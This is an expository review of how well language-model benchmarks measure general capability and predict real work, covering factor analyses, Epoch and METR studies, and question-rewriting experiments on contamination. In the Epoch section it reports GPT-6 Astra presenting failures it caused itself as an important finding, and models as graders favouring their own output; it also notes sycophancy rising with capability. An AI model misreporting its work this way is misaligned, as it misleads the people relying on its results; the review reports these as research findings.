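In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models and found three correlated factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models, which were left after they removed near-duplicates from 3,862 on a public leaderboard, as Kearns (2025) recounts in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find some of the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no statistical model with those divisions fitted the data well enough.

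Later studies mostly found an even larger general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, all of which loaded above 0.76 on the general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a smaller general factor in the data behind the ECI.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Largest component or factor |
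| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of total variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% of total variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of total variance |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About half of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of one benchmark | 72% of common variance |

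The general factor appears stronger in most of these samples than in people, for whom it usually explains 40% to 60% of the variance. But the lowest figure comes from the largest and most varied set of benchmarks, which suggests that the choice of benchmarks may explain part of the difference. The number of smaller factors also varies with the method. A study by Aviya Maimon and colleagues, cited in Zhu's review, used a more lenient rule than parallel analysis and found eight factors among 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

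Epoch's second component was only borderline significant. Its largest positive weights were on tasks in which a model works as an agent, such as operating a computer or doing office jobs, and its largest negative weights were on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Because the first component's weights are all positive, any later component must have some negative ones, so the negative weights don't mean that training Claude as an agent made it worse at mathematics. Claude was weaker in mathematics than its general level would suggest. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and the pattern may change if developers' priorities do.

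In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to individual questions, rather than total scores, from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They compared six possible factor structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They estimated each model's general factor while adjusting for its size, how its developers had tuned it and who had submitted it. The new ranking correlated 0.86 with the original leaderboard, but only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1%, which would be about 40 models, stayed in the top 1%, an example of range restriction in a real leaderboard.

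Krakauer argues that the general factor has recently weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The share fell to 80% for seven models from the next six months and to 64% for four later models. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers moved from simply building larger models to training them to reason at length and use tools.

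Four models are too few to support this explanation, though it is plausible. Once the columns have a mean of zero, four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible with so few models. In all the samples large enough to test, the first component was significant and the second was not.

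Krakauer also removed the first component from five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off between abilities, but the calculation would produce a similar average even without one. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so what remains for each model after removing it must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that always add up to zero and vary equally have an average correlation of −1/4. The negative average is therefore uninformative, though the particular pairs that stay positive, such as competition mathematics with graduate-level science, may still be informative.

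### Why the figures run high

Later models are better at almost everything, which makes any two benchmarks correlate even if they have nothing else in common. In Krakauer's data, release date explains 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark, and 72% on GPQA Diamond. This shared trend alone would make the two correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58. After Krakauer removed the time trend from all five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive, so the trend explains only part of the general factor.

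Zhu made a similar adjustment and got a less certain result. Release date explained about half of the variance in the first factor. Removing its effect cut the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Zhu extracted three factors for this comparison because a single factor would have accounted for 100% of the common variance. Zhu points out that the time trend includes real progress. Removing the trend is right for a buyer choosing between this month's models, who wants to know whether a model that is good at coding for its date is also good at law for its date, but it would be wrong for a regulator asking how far models have come since 2023.

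The improvement of models over time also affects simple correlations. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and cautions that the figure depends on which models are included. One benchmark in the set has scores for models ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which almost any test would rank in the same order.

Missing scores are another difficulty. For its component analysis, Epoch filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. This usually gives a model that did well on the tests it took high scores on the tests it didn't take, so the method partly assumes the pattern that the analysis is meant to detect. The alternative is to drop every model with a gap, which leaves small and unusual samples. Doing so cut Krakauer's sample from 39 models to 19, and Zhu's from 421 configurations to 96.

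The need for complete data can also make the benchmarks more alike. Zhu left out MMMU-Pro, the only benchmark in the set that used images, because requiring scores on it would have reduced the sample from 96 models to at most 66. Kearns's 19 tests were all multiple-choice and all came from one collection, BIG-Bench Hard.

Haznitrama and colleagues' own tests suggest that such selection can hide weak correlations. They adapted three psychological tests of specific mental functions and gave them to ten models. The combined score correlated 0.86 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks. But one of the tests, the visual puzzles known as Raven's matrices, correlated only 0.09 with that average when the models saw the puzzles as images. This is weak evidence, because with ten models the 95% interval around 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. Still, it fits the finding that leading models have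 done much better on visual puzzles when given them as text.

Large samples from public leaderboards can make results look more precise than they are, because many of the models are modified copies of a few originals. Four thousand entries may contain far fewer independent cases. But copies don't necessarily enlarge the general factor. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the first factor's share of the common variance rose to 90%.

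### Separating size from ability

Larger models also tend to do better on most tests, so a general factor might mainly measure size. Kearns tested this on 4,395 openly available models. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the common variance, and model size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns concluded that the factor reflected size rather than a capability.

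The proposed remedy is the "structured capabilities model", which treats size as a cause of each capability:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside an AI model, and w is how much a given capability grows with model size. The remainder lets two models of the same size differ in ability. The capabilities determine the test scores through loadings, as in ordinary factor analysis. Kearns also transformed the scores to undo their S-shaped relation to ability. The transformation stretches out differences near the guessing rate and near 100%.

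With these changes, two large factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the common variance, and a third accounted for 14%. The first is strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third on keeping track of a sequence of changes. Kearns takes this as evidence that size created the illusion of a single general factor.

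The results don't really support that conclusion. Kearns also ran a version that transformed the scores but left size out, and its factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. So the transformation split the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. Size still explains between 38% and 55% of the variation in each of the full model's three factors. The method also allows factors to correlate, so there could be a general factor above them, just as *g* sits above the broad abilities in people.

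Kearns's model scored better than an ordinary factor analysis on two standard measures that reward a good fit and penalise complexity. Kearns also compared it with a method based on principal components by hiding one of the 19 tests at a time and predicting the top fifth of its scores from the rest. The new model's average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. It had a lower error than principal components on 12 of the 19 tests, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the gap came from a single test, on which both did badly.

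Hardy and colleagues looked at much the same leaderboard but drew the opposite conclusion from the link with size, that making a model larger improves its general capability. In their analysis, the general factor rose very consistently with size, while most of the benchmark-specific factors barely changed. Similarly, older children do better on every mental test, so scores from a sample aged 6 to 16 will have a huge general factor. Part of that factor reflects age, but the older children really are more capable. Researchers need to control for age only if they want to know whether a child who is good at one thing for their age is also good at others. In the same way, a link with size weakens the case that a single ability explains why some models are more capable, but it doesn't make an index wrong about which models those are.

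### Deep or contingent?

Epoch's post on Claudiness describes two possible reasons for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take separate work to improve, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

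As with the rival explanations of *g* in people, correlations can't be used to distinguish between the two. In a contingent world, one developer might spend $1 million on each of mathematics, coding and law, a second $2 million on each, and a third $3 million on each. The biggest spender would come first in all three subjects and the smallest last. An analyst with only the scores would find a perfect general factor, even though no work on one subject had helped with another. Adding more models and benchmarks wouldn't reveal the difference as long as developers kept spreading their effort evenly.

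The history of AI offers examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played go better than any human but could do nothing else, while early large language models learned to predict text from the web and then beat specialised systems on many language tasks. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Hardy and colleagues similarly found that models set up with a chat template, a standard format for conversations, did much better on the factor specific to following instructions, but no better on the general factor and worse on one for reasoning about stories. Developers are also paying for training data for particular industries, but this is weaker evidence because such data might still improve other abilities.

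To tell the two apart, researchers have to find or create a case in which effort was uneven. Epoch suggests testing models on an unusual task they weren't trained for and seeing whether the results follow the general dimension. A strong correlation would favour the deep view. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when top models do badly on them. Evaluators could avoid that bias by choosing the tasks before seeing any scores and publishing every result.

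A developer could test this more directly by taking identical copies of one model, giving each copy extra training in a different skill, and measuring all of them on every skill. In a purely deep world, any effective training would improve every skill, whereas in a purely contingent world, each copy would improve only in the skill it was trained on. The most likely result is in between, with mathematics training helping physics a good deal but barely helping image reading. That result would be more useful than confirming either extreme, because it would show which untested abilities evaluators can infer from a given score.

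If the contingent view is right, a regulator can learn from an index score only about abilities that developers have chosen to work on, and a model with special training in biology or hacking could have an ordinary score.

### Do differently named benchmarks measure different things?

A strong general factor makes it harder to show that a benchmark measures something more specific. In Kearns's example, if scores on one mathematics benchmark are no more closely related to scores on another than to scores on a geography quiz, there is little reason to talk of a separate mathematical ability. Evidence that benchmarks measure distinct abilities, known as discriminant evidence, is often thin in AI. Epoch found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

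Zhu looked for such evidence in four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks with several steps. They did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. But the three factors also improved predictions for the academic benchmarks, and their advantage disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees. These results are modest evidence that the scores reflect more than one dimension, and hardly any evidence of a distinct economic dimension.

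*AGC-Bench* (2026) makes a stronger claim for creativity. It tested 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, so fluid reasoning alone does not explain it. But general capability also includes knowledge and skill with language, either of which could still account for much of the factor.

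The question matters most for safety, because a developer could present a rising score on a safety benchmark as progress in safety when the model has only become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues reduced each model's results on ordinary benchmarks to a single capabilities score and compared it with results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability and training compute. These included many tests of alignment and truthfulness, and tests of resistance to a fixed set of attacks. The correlations were much weaker for bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model.

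When a safety benchmark correlates strongly with general capability, a better score is weak evidence that safety work had any effect. It is more useful to compare models of similar general capability. The benchmark still has some value, because a more capable model may really give fewer false answers.

More capable models did worse on sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, and on the risk of helping someone build a weapon. A regulator could reasonably use a general index as an early warning of the weapons risk, even without knowing whether the factor behind the index is deep or contingent. The index would still miss a weaker model with specialised training, so a low score would not be a good reason to skip the weapons test.

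## Prediction studies: do scores forecast performance on real work?

If an index predicts an outcome such as weapons risk, a regulator can use it as a warning even if nobody knows what explains the scores. Evidence that an index predicts an outcome is called criterion evidence. Industrial psychologists gathered it by comparing employees' test scores with their supervisors' ratings. AI researchers have more often used scores on another benchmark as the outcome. Those scores are easy to obtain because they already exist, but predicting them mainly shows that one benchmark resembles another. A hospital considering a model for its paperwork wants to know whether the paperwork will be good enough, and few studies have measured anything like that.

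### Predicting one benchmark from others

Epoch AI uses S-shaped curves to convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into a predicted score on each benchmark. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, these predictions explained an average of 71% of the variance in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Both figures probably overstate how well the index would forecast a new result, because Epoch calculated the index from the same scores. Some of the errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the prediction was too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

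A fairer test is to hide some scores and predict them from the rest. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto did something similar with about 100 public models, calling their approach "observational scaling laws". They reduced each model's results on standard benchmarks to a few principal components, then fitted curves from those components to performance on other tasks. They found that they could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler benchmarks, one of the first signs that such forecasts were possible.

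Later work has extended this to many more benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents BenchPress, a method for filling gaps in a public table of scores. It predicts hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points, and two dimensions are enough to describe most of the table. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) applies the same approach to 54 measures of how well models work as agents. The median error was 6.3 points, 46% lower than a simple baseline's.

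Half of the predictions were off by more than the median error of 4.6 points. This is accurate enough to tell whether a model will score around 40 or around 80, but leading models' scores often differ by less than the error. Scores are also harder to predict for entirely new models. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) describes a test on the BenchPress data that held out whole models, then used up to 15 of each model's scores to predict the rest. With 15 scores revealed, the new method's root-mean-square error was 0.91 standard deviations. An established method's error was 1.18, about as bad as guessing the benchmark's average for every model. These results also look worse than the median error because root-mean-square error gives more weight to large misses.

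### ADeLe: predicting success on each task

A benchmark average can't show which tasks a model will fail. The ADeLe Team tries to predict this by rating the tasks. In ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, experts wrote rubrics for 18 scales, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences, to describe how much of each ability a task demands. Sorting a hospital's billing codes, for example, might need a lot of attention but very little science.

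The team then looks at how often a model succeeds at each level of demand. A model that succeeds on 90% of tasks at level 2 for reasoning, half of those at level 4 and hardly any at level 5 has a reasoning ability of about 4. The team does this for all 18 scales to build a capability profile, then compares the profile with the demands of a new task to predict how the model will perform on it.

The team tested the predictions on 15 models using AUROC, the probability that a task the model solved received a higher predicted chance of success than a task it failed. Random guessing would score 0.5. On new questions from familiar tasks, ADeLe's AUROC averaged 0.82 and ranged from 0.775 to 0.882. On questions from unfamiliar tasks, the average was only slightly lower, at 0.80, with a range of 0.732 to 0.851. In their 2025 preprint, the researchers also reported that ADeLe beat predictors that used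 text embeddings or a fine-tuned language model, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

These figures don't show how much the 18 scales contribute. A model's profile is the same for every task, so its AUROC depends only on how well the ratings sort tasks from easy to hard for that model. A single good rating of overall difficulty might produce much of that ordering. The team argues that a single dimension predicts less well, but it also found that one scale, the time a task would take a person, was very predictive.

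The ratings are also useful for checking benchmarks. The team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with the abilities needed to answer their questions. For both MMLU-Pro and MATH, the two lists covered six abilities in total and shared only one. Both benchmarks are part of the four-benchmark score in the regulator's example.

The ADeLe Team prefers scales defined in advance to the factor studies of AI models. Factor analysis misses any ability that nearly all the models in a sample have or lack, as it does with abilities that nearly all people share. The population of models also changes every few months, unlike the human population, and most studies use too narrow a set of benchmarks. The team thinks this explains why different studies have found one, two or three factors. It objects to the ECI for a similar reason: the scale depends on which other models and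 benchmarks are in the data. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model's ECI can shift slightly when new data arrive, even if the model's own scores haven't changed.

The objection to a shifting scale seems right. The team also claims that it is inconsistent to believe in both one to three underlying abilities and "jaggedness", or uneven performance. That claim is weaker. Zhu's largest component, for example, accounted for 79% of the variance among model configurations, and the other 21% is easily enough for two models with the same total to have different weak spots.

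ADeLe's first version dates from March 2025, and the 15 models go up to OpenAI's o1, so ADeLe's accuracy on today's agents is unknown. All of its test questions come from benchmarks with definite answers.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch's staff have tried to find out whether AI models could do their jobs. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye tested six models on work such as designing graphics and planning research projects (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). There were 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

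The models may have met the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to doing the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A regulator could have made the same mistake with DeepSeek-R1's low scores. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's style. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces if a person had submitted it.

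*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six newer models in November. Again, none met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though they roughly tied at the top of the ECI.

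That 17-point gap is what we would expect from range restriction among leading models. The changes between rounds are consistent with this. Fable's ECI score rose from 166 (in Mantell and Stewart's figures) to a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and its average on Epoch's work rose by 17 points. Astra made a similar gain on the index, but its average on Epoch's work stayed at 65%. If the tasks in the two rounds were comparable, similar gains on the index accompanied very different changes in performance on this work.

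The size of the gap between the two models is uncertain with so few tasks. If there were 11 tasks and the gap varied across them with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average gap would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points, and the 95% interval would run from almost zero to about 34 points.

The choice of tasks may also make the models look worse than they are. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An average that leaves out tasks models have mastered measures their performance on only the rest of the job. Separate indexes for different skills might predict real work better than the total. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored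 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

### METR's time horizon and its study of developers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. Its testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to a model. They fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time and find the time at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure as the "50%-task-completion time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

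METR's time horizon comes from a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, as other benchmark scores do, although hours sound closer to real work than points on an index. Epoch fitted a line from its capability estimates to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models METR had measured, then checked it on the other 40%. The estimates explained 85% of the variance, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. This is a good prediction, but it is mostly evidence that one benchmark predicts another.

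The same proportional increase in task length doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

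METR has also had trouble measuring the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task set contained few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated the human time for these instead of measuring it. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on tasks that a program can check is therefore weak evidence of good judgement.

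METR's best-known field study measured a different outcome, whether AI helped people work faster. In the randomised trial, published in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The main models they used had horizons of up to about an hour on METR's own tasks, so success on those tasks didn't translate into faster work. Those models are now long out of date, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data on how AI accelerates developers. The trial is still a good reason not to use people's own impressions of AI as a criterion.

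### Different measures of paid work

Two 2025 projects tried to build a criterion that covers much more of the economy. OpenAI's GDPval contains tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, and a project counts as automated only if a reasonable client would accept the result.

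In the first results, experts judged the work of GPT-5, which had an AGI Score of 57%, to be at least as good as the professional's on GDPval about 40% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the freelance projects, and the best agent completed 2.5%. Much stronger models have come out since, so these numbers don't measure what AI can do now, but they show how much a score's accuracy as a forecast can depend on which work it is used to predict. GDPval's tasks come with the files they need and have a clear end product, while many of the freelance projects are large jobs with several parts, such as animation or architectural design. Even if a benchmark score had predicted GDPval results perfectly, anyone who read it as the share of jobs that AI could do would have greatly overestimated how much of the freelance work it could complete.

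Recent measures disagree about rankings too. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. They think the most advanced models will matter far more in some fields than in others. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, ahead of Fable 5.2, despite being poor at software engineering. In the same month, it trailed Fable 5.2 by 17 points on Epoch's work.

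Both results could be right, because Epoch's staff do different work from chip designers and traders. A buyer should prefer the measure closer to the work they need done. A regulator who wants one ranking for all professional work has to decide how much weight to give each profession, which is the same problem as weighting the domains of the AGI Score.

### When each step holds but the conclusion fails

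People often infer an ability from a test score, then infer success in practice from that ability. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* argues that this reasoning requires both good evidence for each step and that each study start from the result of the one before. To check the second requirement, an evaluator compares the system, cases, conditions, outcome and period in one study's result with those in the next study's starting point.

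The paper's example is a law firm that uses AI to draft research memos. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that finds its own texts. If the product misses a controlling case in 20% of its searches, a fifth of the final memos could still have a serious defect, because the questions didn't test searching and the lawyers weren't looking for missing cases. Something similar has happened with commercial products. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

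The chain can fail even when the studies match on all five points. Suppose that reviewers can see an invented citation but not a missing case. For any one system, assuming that review adds no new defects:

defective final memos = defective drafts × share of those defects that reviewers miss

The table gives invented figures for 100 drafts from each of two systems.

| | Lower benchmark score | Higher benchmark score |
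| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts with an invented citation | 43 | 2 |
| Drafts with a missing case | 1 | 4 |
| All defective drafts | 44 | 6 |
| Defective memos if reviewers miss 10% | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Defective memos in fact | 1 | 4 |

The higher-scoring system produces fewer defective drafts, and reviewers catch 90% of all defects (45 out of 50). But combining these facts ranks the systems in the wrong order, because reviewers miss two-thirds of the higher-scoring system's defects. To predict the final result, the firm needs the reviewers' miss rate for each system, not just the average.

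The argument also applies to an inference many forecasters make about AI research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style time horizons estimated from models' ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the same models, the estimated horizon at an 80% success rate was 33 times as long as OpenAI's data implied and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September 2026, the estimate was 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures imply about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

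Each step has some support, since the ECI predicts the time horizon well and the horizon correctly describes results on METR's tasks. But those tasks differ from a company's daily work in almost every way. METR mostly used tasks that people had completed and a program could check, whereas researchers' requests may be unclear or depend on years of earlier code, and the result has to satisfy a colleague. The conversion also rests on data from 2025, when the best models had much shorter horizons. Naam's comparison therefore supports the argument in *When benchmark inferences do not compose* that two inferences can each have support without justifying the conclusion drawn by combining them.

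The size of Naam's ratios is less convincing, because the 80% standard is very sensitive to impossible requests. If 15% of the requests at a company can't be completed as written, whatever their length, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If making a task five times as long divides the odds of success by four, the impossible requests alone make the 80% horizon five times shorter. That would explain a large part of the 33-fold gap without any difference in the model's ability. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison.

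The result also depends on the chosen success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is one of the sources of Naam's data. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The horizon at 50% success would therefore be around two hours, roughly ten times as long as at 80%. Success also varied widely by kind of task. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

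A firm can avoid the chain altogether by taking a sample of its own requests, having the AI system and its reviewers handle them as usual, and counting the defects in the final work. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* calls this "replacement" because the local study takes the place of the argument from the benchmark. For example, Epoch can use the study of its own work to decide whether to automate a task, and the study would be just as useful for that purpose if the ECI didn't exist. For the same reason, a good local result doesn't validate the benchmark. Validating it would require comparing several systems with different scores on the same work.

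### Too few models, and the cost of testing more

Six models are too few to estimate how well an index predicts real work. If index scores and work scores correlated at 0.8 across six models, the 95% interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.98, or from no relationship to a nearly perfect one. Studies that predict one benchmark from others have far more data. In *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026), the average error in predicting a left-out benchmark was 11 to 21 points after training on one model. It fell to between 4 and 10 points with the largest training sets, and levelled off only beyond 64 models, far more than any study of real work has included.

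Cost is the main obstacle. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the agents hadn't seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. In Epoch's study, staff had to grade the work by hand. Grading by AI models would be much cheaper, but Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

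Testing older and weaker models alongside the leading ones would add data, usually at little cost. It would also widen the range of scores and so raise the correlation, so evaluators would need to report the result for the leading models separately. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.55 to 0.92. That would be enough to show that the index predicts performance on the work, but not to choose between two models with the same score.

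## Experiments that change the score without changing the ability

An evaluator who can't afford a study of real work can still test a benchmark by changing something that should have no effect on the ability, such as the wording of the questions, and keeping everything else the same. If the score changes, part of it was measuring something else. For example, if a model scores 80% on the original problems and 70% on equally hard new ones, about 10 points of the original score probably came from having seen the problems before. Correlations between benchmarks can't show this, because familiarity could raise scores on many of them at once. The conclusion depends on the new problems being equally hard, which is often the weak point of these experiments.

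### Rewriting the questions

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix 500 real bugs from public Python projects. Because the projects are public, a model may have seen both the bug and its fix in training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the code without changing what it does. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions (a function group called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), changed the order of definitions within files, and rewrote the code near each bug. They ran each project's own tests to confirm that the reordered and rewritten code still worked and still had the bug.

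| Model | Original code | Disguised code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Renaming alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug reports lowered them by at most 2 points. The models also took more steps. GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more, most of them spent navigating the code. On one bug in Django, a popular web framework, an agent needed 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

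Disguised code might be harder to work with, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This control is weaker than it looks because the model lost only about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and a similar loss here would have been four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The number of steps, which rose by only 8% on the new tasks, is better evidence. It suggests that most of the extra work on the old tasks came from losing familiar names.

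However, a model can know Django well without having memorised the answers. A company that uses Django could reasonably count this familiarity as part of the model's ability, while a company with its own private code should expect performance closer to the lower score.

Rewording can also change answers for reasons unrelated to memory. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several wordings of each question from four benchmarks. Average accuracy usually moved by less than 5 points, but on some benchmarks up to 23% of the questions changed between right and wrong. On the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% with the original wording and 89.7% on average across all wordings. If GPT-4.1 had only memorised the original questions, it should have failed most of the rewordings, but its most common answer to each question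 was right 93.6% of the time. Random changes alone will lower the average of a model that gets 94% right, because it has many more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

The wording of multiple-choice options also affects scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes an experiment on three small models in which only the correct option was replaced, using whichever paraphrase scored highest. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a school science test, rose by about 8% for the smallest model and 14% for the other two. Picking the best paraphrase guarantees some gain, so these figures indicate how much wording can change a score rather than its usual effect.

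A score that stays the same when questions are altered is also ambiguous. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) examines MNLI, a benchmark on which models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some of its sentences contain cues that give away the answer. The researchers wrote 368 new items that the models couldn't have seen before, and all eight models tested relied on the same kind of cue. Models can therefore keep their scores on altered questions without having memorised the originals or understood the sentences.

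Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports one of the clearest results in a benchmark's favour. CharXiv Reasoning asks questions about charts from scientific papers, and Anthropic found most of its questions and answers in the model's training data. Testers therefore altered 100 items so that the memorised answer would be wrong, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, so exposure to the answers evidently hadn't raised their scores much. The altered items may have been slightly easier, which could hide a small effect of memorisation but probably not a large one.

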